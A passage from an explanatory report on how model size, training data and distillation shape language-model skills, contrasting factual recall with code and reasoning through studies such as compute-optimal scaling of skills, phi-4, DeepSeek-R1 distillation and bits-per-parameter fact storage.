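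Minniti and colleagues show that depth could produce the power law in how often skills are used. They expect a few basic skills, such as identifying a noun phrase, to help almost everywhere, and many specialized skills, such as finding an off-by-one error in a loop, to be built from them. If each further level of depth multiplies the total number of skills by ten and makes a typical skill 22 times rarer, the frequencies follow the power law of the quantization model with α = 0.34. In that case, ranking skills by frequency would also roughly rank them by depth.

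A language-model version of Liu and colleagues' control could separate the effects of rarity and depth. Researchers could invent a table that assigns each of 100 tokens to another, then plant problems in the training text that require one, two, four or eight lookups in a row. They would make each length equally frequent and train models of several sizes. If only rarity matters, models should start to solve all lengths at about the same size, but if depth matters, longer chains should need larger models. Repeating the experiment at several frequencies would show how much extra frequency makes up for an extra step. Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with planted tasks but did not vary the number of steps.

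### Common mechanisms that are hard to learn

The control experiment also shows that a skill can be learned late without being rare. In a January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud suggests that scale may add both increasingly rare knowledge and mechanisms that models use often but that are hard to learn. The composite parity task is a small example, since it made up a fifth of the data but was the last task the networks learned. In Minniti and colleagues' theory, a mechanism 100 times as common as another but 1,000 times as difficult takes ten times as long to learn.

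In ordinary text, keeping track of which claims an argument has already established may be a skill built from other skills. It would help with essays, proofs, contracts and computer programs, so larger models that learned it would improve at many things at once. If they instead learned many rare facts, each fact would help with only a few questions.

Michaud guesses that reinforcement learning adds more of these mechanisms. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning usually rewards a whole attempt at a task, so a habit of checking intermediate results could decide whether a model gets the reward on thousands of different problems, even if it helps predict very few tokens in ordinary text. But a model that completes a ten-step task only once in a million attempts almost never receives a reward to learn from, a difficulty that pretraining does not have. By the arithmetic above,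 raising the reliability of each step from 25% to 80% would increase the success rate from about one in a million to one in nine. Better pretraining could therefore make a deep skill learnable through reinforcement learning without teaching the skill itself.

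## Factual knowledge and code under the same compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it for a larger model or for more training text. If the best split between the two differs by skill, extra parameters and extra data add different skills, even when they lower the average loss equally. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* by comparing factual questions with code.

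### How an IsoFLOP curve works

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a budget of 6×10¹⁸ FLOP allows any combination where parameters times tokens equals 10¹⁸. For example, a model with 100 million parameters could train on 10 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on a billion tokens.

To find the best combination of model size and amount of training text, researchers train models of many sizes on the same compute budget and plot their loss against their size. The resulting IsoFLOP curve ("iso" means equal) is shaped like a valley because the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest are trained on too little text. Researchers fit a parabola to the points and take its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced these curves and found that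 model size and training text should grow about equally as compute increases. Developers drew from it a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the best model for 6×10¹⁸ FLOP has about 220 million parameters and is trained on 4.5 billion tokens.

An IsoFLOP curve normally shows average loss on general text, but Roberts and colleagues drew separate curves for individual skills. They call a skill capacity-hungry if the best model for it at a given compute budget is larger than the best model for average loss, and data-hungry if that model is smaller and therefore trained on more text. Both terms describe how best to divide a fixed budget between parameters and data, so a data-hungry skill can still improve with more parameters.

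### Nineteen datasets

The researchers used nine compute budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. About 58% of the training documents were rich in facts and 20% contained code. Of the 19 test datasets, nine covered factual questions, such as trivia and the more factual subjects in the MMLU exams. Some of these questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers removed the passages so that the models had to rely on memory. The other ten datasets covered code, from short functions to repairs in large software projects. For every dataset, the researchers measured a model's loss on the correct answer, not whether the model could produce it.

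Roberts and colleagues formed their hypotheses on nine of the datasets and tested them on the other ten. In both groups, every factual dataset was capacity-hungry and every code dataset was data-hungry. They left one code dataset, SWE-bench, out of the averages because its estimated best model at the smallest budgets was smaller than any they had trained. Including it would have strengthened the pattern. The test was less independent for facts than for code, because the factual questions in both groups came from the same four collections.

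### Changing the share of relevant text

The training text contained almost three times as much factual material as code, which could have caused the difference. To test this, the researchers varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. In separate runs, they varied the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. They trained 16 models on each mixture at the smallest compute budget.

Training on a larger share of text relevant to a skill lowered the loss on that skill. At the highest shares of code, the loss on code was lower than with the next larger compute budget and the original mixture. The best model size for each skill also grew as the share of relevant text rose, presumably because a model that sees plenty of examples is limited more by its size. The best sizes for facts and code were the same when the training text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material.

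But at equal shares of relevant text, facts still needed a larger model than code, and the best size for facts rose faster as the share grew. The original mixture therefore does not explain the whole difference.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because facts are harder to compress. A few syntax rules and common patterns account for much code, while a model has to store each birth date separately. This resembles Branwen's contrast between sums, which follow a rule, and names, which do not. In the quantization model, a fact would need few examples relative to the space it takes up, while a programming rule would need many.

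The study did not test this explanation directly, but the gap between facts and code was wider for tests that used only Python. Tests that included less common programming languages required more capacity, perhaps because small models can't learn the rules of a language they rarely see and have to memorize fragments instead. If so, a skill's rarity can affect whether a model learns it as a rule or as a collection of facts.

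Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, found contrary evidence. Pandey generated text from artificial grammars of increasing complexity and measured how far gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, could shrink it. Text that was harder to compress favoured more data over more parameters. Since gzip shrinks code more than ordinary prose, code should favour parameters. However, gzip mostly detects repetition within a passage rather than rules that hold across millions of documents. Pandey's grammars also contained no facts to memorize, and the models trained on at most 100 million tokens.

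### Larger models or longer training

Under the same compute budget, a model larger than the optimal size and one smaller than it can have the same average loss. Roberts and colleagues' results imply that the larger model, trained on less text, should be relatively better at facts, and the smaller one at code.

The position of the valley can't show whether enlarging a model helps facts more than code. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models only on code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, and agree that code needs a lot of data relative to model size. They then tested three ways to split a larger compute budget, 5.36×10²¹ FLOP, between parameters and data. The last two columns of the table give estimates of how much of the loss comes from too few parameters and how much from too little data. These estimates use their fitted version of Hoffmann and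 colleagues' formula.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Measured loss | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

The formula overestimated the total loss by 2% to 3%, so the last two columns are approximate. They still show why the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a poor choice for code. At that ratio, limited data accounts for about four times as much loss as limited parameters.

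Yet Luo and colleagues also found that extra parameters reduced the loss on code more than on ordinary text. In their formula, multiplying the parameters by ten removes about two-thirds of the loss due to limited parameters, while multiplying the data by ten removes only half of the loss due to limited data. Code needs so much data here partly because adding parameters quickly makes up for having too few. They attribute the slow gains from data to repetition in code, since a model has to be trained on a lot of it to encounter something new.

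The safer conclusion is that, under a fixed compute budget, moving compute from training text to parameters, starting from the split that minimizes average loss, should improve factual recall but worsen performance on code. Adding parameters without cutting the training text can improve both.

Developers also often choose long training because it lets them use a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 tokens per parameter only minimizes the training loss for a given training budget and doesn't account for this saving. Google, for example, trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter. Compared with a larger model of equal average loss, such small models should be better at code and worse at obscure facts.

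Small models can outperform larger ones even on factual recall when both get the same compute for answering. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave models with fewer than a billion parameters equal compute for answering and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. A model with 84 million parameters could make about 12 attempts for each one by a model with 901 million. On simple factual recall, the smaller model solved 14.6% of the questions and the larger one 5.8%. Small models trained on more text did better on all eight tasks. But this scoring assumes that someone can recognize the right answer, which is easier for code because a programmer can run all 12 programs to see which one works. A person with 12 different birth dates still has to look up the right one.

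### How much the split matters at larger scale

The experiments that varied the training text used only 6×10¹⁸ FLOP, because repeating them at every budget would have meant training more than a thousand more models. Even the largest budget in the main experiment, 3×10²¹ FLOP, was about 1/13,000 of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

The difference may shrink with scale. Roberts and colleagues also measured loss on general collections of web text and code. At the smallest budget, the best model size differed by more than 30% depending on the collection. At the three largest budgets, the difference was smaller but still above 10%.

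IsoFLOP curves also become flatter as compute grows, so missing the lowest point raises loss less. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the parabola method would recommend about 60% too many tokens at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, but that this would waste only 6.5% of the training compute. If curves for individual skills are equally flat, a 10% difference in the best model size would have little effect on what a frontier model can do. Roberts and colleagues suspect that the curves may look less flat when researchers measure correct answers instead of loss.

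Estimates from different studies are hard to compare. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for one compute budget as either 40 or 73 billion parameters, depending on the training text and the fitting method. Their curves for code suggested that parameters should grow slightly faster than data, whereas Luo and colleagues' fit implies the reverse. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter across all the methods it used to select web text. The contrast between facts and code within Roberts and colleagues' experiments is therefore more reliable than any particular ratio.

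### Mathematics and multi-step reasoning

Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. The two do seem related, since *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) found that models reason best in ordinary language when code makes up 15% to 25% of their training text. But much code is routine, so its preference for data could come from its repetitiveness rather than the reasoning it requires.

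Better evidence on reasoning comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Adding experts gives a model more storage with almost no extra computation per token, whereas adding parameters to an ordinary model increases both.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained mixture-of-experts models and ordinary models on 65 billion tokens. On factual questions, the mixture-of-experts models did about as well as ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, despite using far fewer of them for each token. They did worse than those models on mathematics and everyday common sense, where performance also depended on how many parameters the model used for each token.

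Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts could make reasoning worse. They trained every model on 125 billion tokens. As the number of experts grew, pretraining loss kept falling and trivia scores kept rising, but scores on school mathematics problems peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter (counting the parameters of all experts) and then declined. Code scores followed a similar pattern once the models used enough parameters per token. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised scores, but neither it nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the peak.

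This supports the contrast between facts and reasoning, but more training text per parameter helps reasoning only up to a point, since performance on mathematics also fell when models had too few parameters for their training text. Researchers also disagree about which tasks belong in each category. Nakamura and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a test of memory, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as reasoning.

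Another way to separate storage from computation is to run the same layers of a network several times before each prediction. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that this repetition did not increase the factual knowledge stored per parameter but greatly improved performance on tasks that combine several facts. Part of an ordinary larger model's advantage in reasoning may therefore come from more computation rather than more storage.

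Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models to connect two, three or four facts without writing out the steps. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, while the number of layers needed grew only linearly. Starting with easier problems reduced the need for data but did not eliminate it. This task is closer to a test of compositional depth than code is, and the results suggest that deep skills can require a lot of data when a model does not write out its steps.

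Such reasoning still needs parameters. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models on networks of facts, such as who is whose father, and tested whether they could infer missing ones, such as who is whose grandfather. For each network, the inferences stopped improving beyond a certain model size. Parameters beyond that size still lowered the training loss, but in long training runs they made the inferences worse. Adding more facts to the training data improved the inferences and raised the model size at which they stopped improving.

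## Small models that match larger ones through curated data and distillation

A skill that first appears in large models may not require a large model. Developers can test this by trying to teach the skill to a small model through curated data or distillation. If they succeed, a model can have the skill without extra parameters, though extra parameters may still help a model learn it from ordinary text.

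Developers have two main ways to help a small model match a larger one. They can select or write training text that teaches a skill more directly than web pages do, or they can use distillation, which means training the small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The methods overlap because a larger model usually writes this training text. Both have worked far better for reasoning than for factual recall.

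### Textbooks for small models

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known small models trained on carefully chosen text. The series began in 2023 with the paper *Textbooks Are All You Need*. Later versions were also trained on clear explanations and exercises, many of them synthetic, meaning written by a language model.

*TinyGSM* (2023) applied distillation to school mathematics. The researchers showed a GPT model existing word problems and asked it for similar ones, with short programs as solutions. This produced 1.8 billion tokens for about $3,600. A phi model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on these problems, solved 81.5% of a standard test set when a second small model chose among its attempts. The skill was narrow, since the training problems closely imitated the kind in the test.

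Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, used synthetic text for a general model. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text made up 40% of the total and rewritten web pages another 15%. The researchers produced much of it roughly as follows:

1. Select passages from web pages, books and code that contain a lot of reasoning.
2. Have a language model find the chain of reasoning in each passage and turn it into a question with a worked answer.
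3. Generate several answers to each question. Discard the question if all the answers agree, because it is too easy, or if they are entirely inconsistent, because it is too hard or ambiguous.
4. Run any code to check that it works.
5. Repeat the text during training. Phi-4 went through its synthetic text almost 14 times, but through its ordinary web pages only about once.

Synthetic text makes rare skills much more common in the training data. Suppose a step in algebra helps to predict one in a million tokens of web text, but one in 20,000 tokens of synthetic text. If 40% of the training text is synthetic, the step becomes about 20 times as common. In the quantization model with α = 0.34, a network trained only on web text would need about nine times as many parameters to learn that step.

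Synthetic text can also make a skill easier to learn. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues point out that a person's written solution to a mathematics problem might start with the final answer, so a model training on it has to predict the answer before seeing any of the steps. In a solution written by a language model, each token follows more directly from the ones before it, so the model in training makes many easier predictions instead of one hard one. Phi-4's results therefore don't separate the benefit of making skills more common from the benefit of making them easier to learn.

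### Reasoning and recall in phi-4

The table compares phi-4 with its predecessor, with a larger open model and with GPT-4o, which was phi-4's teacher. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size.

| Test | phi-3 (14B) | phi-4 (14B) | Qwen 2.5 (72B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7.6 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 39.4 |

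Phi-4 beat its teacher on mathematics and science but scored less than a tenth as high on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the researchers trained phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer. This reduced made-up answers but also lowered its SimpleQA score. Refusals can't explain most of the gap, though, because none of the three 14-billion-parameter models in the comparison scored above 8.

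The choice of training text also affects recall. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text, repeating each source more than 20 times. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3 on a programming test and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on trivia questions. When rewritten web pages replaced half of the synthetic text, the trivia gap shrank to 7.7 points. In smaller experiments on the mixture, adding ordinary web pages raised trivia scores. A textbook teaches methods and leaves out most of the names and dates found on the web, so small models lack some facts because their training text omits them.

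In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) then taught phi-4 to reason at length. They collected more than 1.4 million prompts, concentrating on problems at the limit of phi-4's ability, and trained the model on step-by-step solutions generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. They also trained one version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems.

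Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 78.0% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 48 times as many parameters, solved 70.4%. Because the exam has only 30 problems and scores vary a lot between runs, the researchers averaged 50 runs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's reinforcement learning included no programming, and it scored 53.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 65.9% for R1.

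The Kitab test shows the contrast with recall more directly, because models answer the same questions with and without reference documents. A typical task is to list all the books an author wrote between two dates. From memory, Phi-4-reasoning-plus listed 6.3% of the right books and GPT-4o listed 20.3%. With documents, Phi-4-reasoning-plus found 75.4% and GPT-4o found 69.2%. The small model could apply the conditions in the question but could recall few of the books.

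The reasoning training slightly reduced recall from memory, which was 8.2% for the original phi-4, but a larger share of the books the model listed were correct. The teacher, o3-mini, probably had little such knowledge to pass on, as it recalled only 4.2% of the books. The researchers had also favoured prompts that required reasoning over ones that tested facts.

### How distillation works

In the standard form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities for the next token, instead of only predicting the token that came next in the text. The student's loss at each position is

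−Σ p(a) · ln q(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's.

Suppose a sentence begins "She sat down on the" and continues with "sofa". Ordinary training would raise only the probability of "sofa". If the teacher gives 40% to "sofa", 40% to "chair" and 20% to "floor", a student trained to match those probabilities learns from this one sentence roughly how plausible each word is. Without the teacher, it would need many similar sentences to learn this.

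A simpler method is to train the student on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities. It works well for reasoning because a written solution contains the intermediate steps, so the student doesn't have to find them. In *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), for example, distillation raised a 3.8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME problems from 10.0% to 43.3%. Further training on pairs of better and worse solutions raised it to 50.0%.

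### A distilled model and one trained directly

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers used it to produce 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them, with no reinforcement learning. They also trained one of the same base models, with 32 billion parameters, directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. In the majority vote, the model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer counts.

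| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority vote | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

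The distilled 32-billion-parameter model did much better than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so a network of that size can hold more reasoning skill than this amount of reinforcement learning produced. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but DeepSeek's researchers expect that it would take enormous computing power and might still fall short. Creating the training examples for distillation took about 5,000 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, took 101,000.

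Size still mattered among the distilled models, but on the AIME it seems to have affected reliability more than the range of problems they could solve. With a single attempt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one, but with a majority vote across multiple attempts, both solved 25 of the 30 problems. The smaller model also had a head start in mathematics because its base model had specialized in it, which may be why it lagged further behind in programming.

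The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters but does nearly as much computation per token, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The result shows that a student can reason almost as well as R1 with far less storage. The smaller students are better evidence that it can also do so with less computation per token.

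DeepSeek's researchers tested the students on mathematics, science and programming, but not on factual recall. The students came closest to R1 in mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 91% of R1's score on the AIME, and 87% of R1's scores on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. GPQA requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, which could explain why the model was further behind R1 on it than on the AIME, but a difference this small may have other causes.

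### Limits on what a student can learn

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the standard form of distillation in models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that a student's loss follows a formula that can be written as

L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the student is trained on. The other letters are fitted constants, except for g, which depends on how much better the teacher is than a model with N parameters trained on D tokens without a teacher.

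A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Up to a point, the first effect is larger and the student improves. Beyond that point, a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.

The teacher's size does not appear in the formula, so a small teacher trained for longer is as useful as a large one with the same loss. When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute used to train and run the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

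Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation helped most when the student had a modest amount of training text. With enough text, ordinary training always caught up. Even the best possible teacher could only bring a student with unlimited text to the loss it would have reached alone, so in this setting distillation helps a small model approach its limit faster without changing that limit. They also found that training a teacher for a single student wastes compute, since training the student directly gives a lower loss for the same total compute.

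This is compatible with DeepSeek's result. Busbridge and colleagues measured average loss on web text, and their teacher and student learned from the same kind of text. R1's solutions contain long chains of reasoning that are rare on the web, so its students had better material as well as a teacher. A student's average loss on web text might hardly change while it gets much better at mathematics.

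### The strongest small models of 2026

Distillation and reinforcement learning have since worked in even smaller models. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 80.2 on a later version of LiveCodeBench. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with almost five times as many parameters, scored lower on the same version. The researchers hypothesize that solving problems with checkable answers depends mainly on searching for a solution, respecting constraints and correcting errors, and much less on stored knowledge. The score supports this for programming contests, where a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it.

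Very small models can still be difficult to teach. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that its 3-billion-parameter model became brittle and repeated itself, sometimes without ever stopping, when it was fine-tuned on written reasoning. Training it to match a larger teacher model's output probabilities made it less wordy and stabilized the reinforcement learning that followed. Those probabilities may contain information that a small model needs and can't get from the text alone.

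Models with around 30 billion parameters now compete with far larger ones on broad sets of tests. In August 2026, Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion. The index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, combines the results of many tests. If the two larger models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, as R1 does, the difference in computation is again much smaller than the difference in size.

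Some small models also score higher than larger ones on user preference. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports an Elo score of 1451 for a 31-billion-parameter model, compared with 1416 for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters and 1354 for an OpenAI model with about 120 billion. Such scores usually come from people choosing the better of two answers, so they also reflect style. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Qwen 3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B highest in that size range.

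Another approach is to reuse the same parameters several times. Inkling 2 Mini, an open model that Thinking Machines released in November 2026, repeats its layers in a loop and runs on a laptop. The company says looping lets the model reason for longer (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). In earlier experiments, such loops improved reasoning without increasing the number of facts a model could store.

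### Capability density

Researchers at Tsinghua University have tried to measure how quickly small models are catching up. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. For example, if a reference model needs 12 billion parameters to score 60% on a set of tests, a newer model that scores 60% with 4 billion has a density of 3.

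According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*, the highest density among 51 open models doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, a trend the researchers call the Densing Law. At that rate, density rose by a factor of about 170 over the 26 months, so performance that took 175 billion parameters at the start would take about 1 billion at the end.

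Some of this growth came from training small models for longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The corrected Chinchilla formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens about the same loss as a 48-billion-parameter model trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Longer training alone would give the smaller model 3.4 times the density of the larger one.

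The measure also becomes less reliable where scores level off. If a reference model scores 80% with 30 billion parameters and 82% with 70 billion, a developer who raises a model's score from 80% to 82% through better answer formatting more than doubles its density. Because the Densing Law follows the highest density at each date, it is especially sensitive to models that do unusually well on the chosen tests.

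A single density value also doesn't distinguish between skills. Phi-4 would have a high density on mathematics problems and a very low one on SimpleQA. The rapid growth in density on general benchmarks may therefore not extend to obscure facts.

### How long small models take to catch up

Epoch AI compared the best models with those that can run on one high-end gaming graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. In August 2025, the models that could run on such a card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

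The lag seems to have been similar in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that small open models could match the scores of leading reasoning models from less than a year earlier, even without reasoning at length. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, a summary of Artificial Analysis's results, puts Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. The two small models are about the size of the largest in Epoch AI's comparison.

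Other recent estimates cover open models of any size. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026 it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. Small open models can't lag less than the best open models, so these figures are a lower limit on the lag for small models.

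### Are small models tuned to the tests?

Epoch AI warns that the developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag on benchmarks. A model's score can overstate its general ability if its training data included the test questions or a large number of similar ones.

Phi-4's mathematics results do not come from memorized questions. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues tested it on the November 2024 AMC, a set of US school competitions held after they had collected all the training text. They ran the test only after settling the model's design, and Phi-4 scored higher than much larger models. The 2025 AIME was also new when researchers tested Phi-4-reasoning on it.

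Extensive practice on similar questions is harder to rule out. Microsoft's researchers wrote a private test of varied skills, such as debugging programs and finding errors in proofs. Phi-4 scored 56.2 on it and GPT-4o scored 72.4, even though phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on MATH and GPQA. The researchers had used this test to guide phi-4's development, which should have helped its score. Phi-4 also followed detailed instructions much less reliably than GPT-4o.

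The reasoning versions provide some evidence of broader skill, although tuning can make a small model look more versatile than it is. They improved by 30 to 60 percentage points on planning and algorithmic problems that their training hadn't targeted, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone. On an updated version of the private test, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 74.2 and GPT-4o scored 73.1.

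### Discovering a skill and holding it

A more basic objection is that the small models needed a teacher model. GPT-4o helped write phi-4's synthetic training data, o3-mini wrote the solutions used to train phi-4's reasoning versions, and R1 generated the examples for DeepSeek's distilled models. If only a large model could have produced this material, the skills did depend on size, even though smaller models could then learn them.

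The objection is right about discovering a skill, which means learning it from text or rewards that don't spell it out. But that can require a different model size from holding the skill, which means being able to carry it out once training has taught it. In the composite parity experiments, for example, networks of the same size learned the full task only if they could also practise its parts, so they could hold a skill they couldn't discover without help.

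DeepSeek's early experiments suggest that discovery also depends on size in language models. Before training R1, its researchers tried reinforcement learning on an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The same approach worked with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Yet a distilled model with 7 billion parameters solved more than half of the AIME problems in a single attempt.

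However, better pretraining text made discovery possible at a size where it had previously failed. DeepSeek's researchers also applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that had specialized in mathematics during pretraining. It solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while a conventionally fine-tuned version solved 7.9%. The base model came out before the first reasoning models, so it had not learned from their solutions.

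A teacher doesn't have to be large, or even better than its student. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o3-mini, but Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's loss matters rather than its size. Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on mathematics partly because its developers filtered the teacher's answers. They generated several answers to a question, kept the most common one and tested code by running it. If a teacher solves a problem only occasionally but developers can recognize the correct solutions, they can train the student on those alone. Skills without checkable answers, such as judging a business plan, are harder to improve this way.

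Facts are different because a small model can fail to memorize them even when its training text states them plainly. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, a small model trained repeatedly on the invented biographies recalled almost none of them, although the text stated the facts as clearly as a teacher model could have.

Reasoning skills that appear first in large models may therefore be hard to discover but compact once learned. Developers can often wait for a smaller model to acquire such a skill, but a model that needs to know more facts requires more parameters or a source to consult. Large models may still be necessary for progress, and DeepSeek's researchers expect that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can't show how much a small model could hold in principle, because it only transfers skills that a teacher has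 already learned.

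## Obscure facts as a measure of model size

Developers can train small models to reason almost as well as much larger ones, but small models still recall facts poorly. If recall requires parameters, the number of obscure facts a model can recall should roughly indicate its size. Two studies in 2026 tested this on dozens of models from different companies. They are the best evidence that size increases rare knowledge in the models people use, since most of the experiments with planted facts used much smaller models.

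### Why an arbitrary fact takes up space

No general rule gives the year a particular museum opened, so a model has to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year that could be any of about 500. Picking one of 500 equally likely years takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, and a model that has not stored those bits has to guess. Related knowledge can reduce the number of bits needed. If a model knows that a country founded all its universities after 1950, only about 75 years remain possible, and a university's founding year takes just over 6 bits.

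Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; a different Li), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted bits in this way for biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. The birth date takes 16 bits because there are 67,200 possible dates. The city of work takes almost none because it is always the employer's headquarters city. One person's details take about 48 bits, including one for the pronoun. With a million people, recording which of 160 million possible names are in use adds about 7 bits per person, so a million biographies contain about 55 million bits.

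Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of many sizes on such biographies and found that the networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width. At that rate, a million biographies need about 27 million parameters. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

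Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and found that they memorized about 3.6 bits per parameter (*How much do language models memorize?*). Li therefore uses a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for a family of networks that memorized random labels.

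At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Real models of that size contain far less knowledge. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, could not give Li the founding date of Hunan Normal University.

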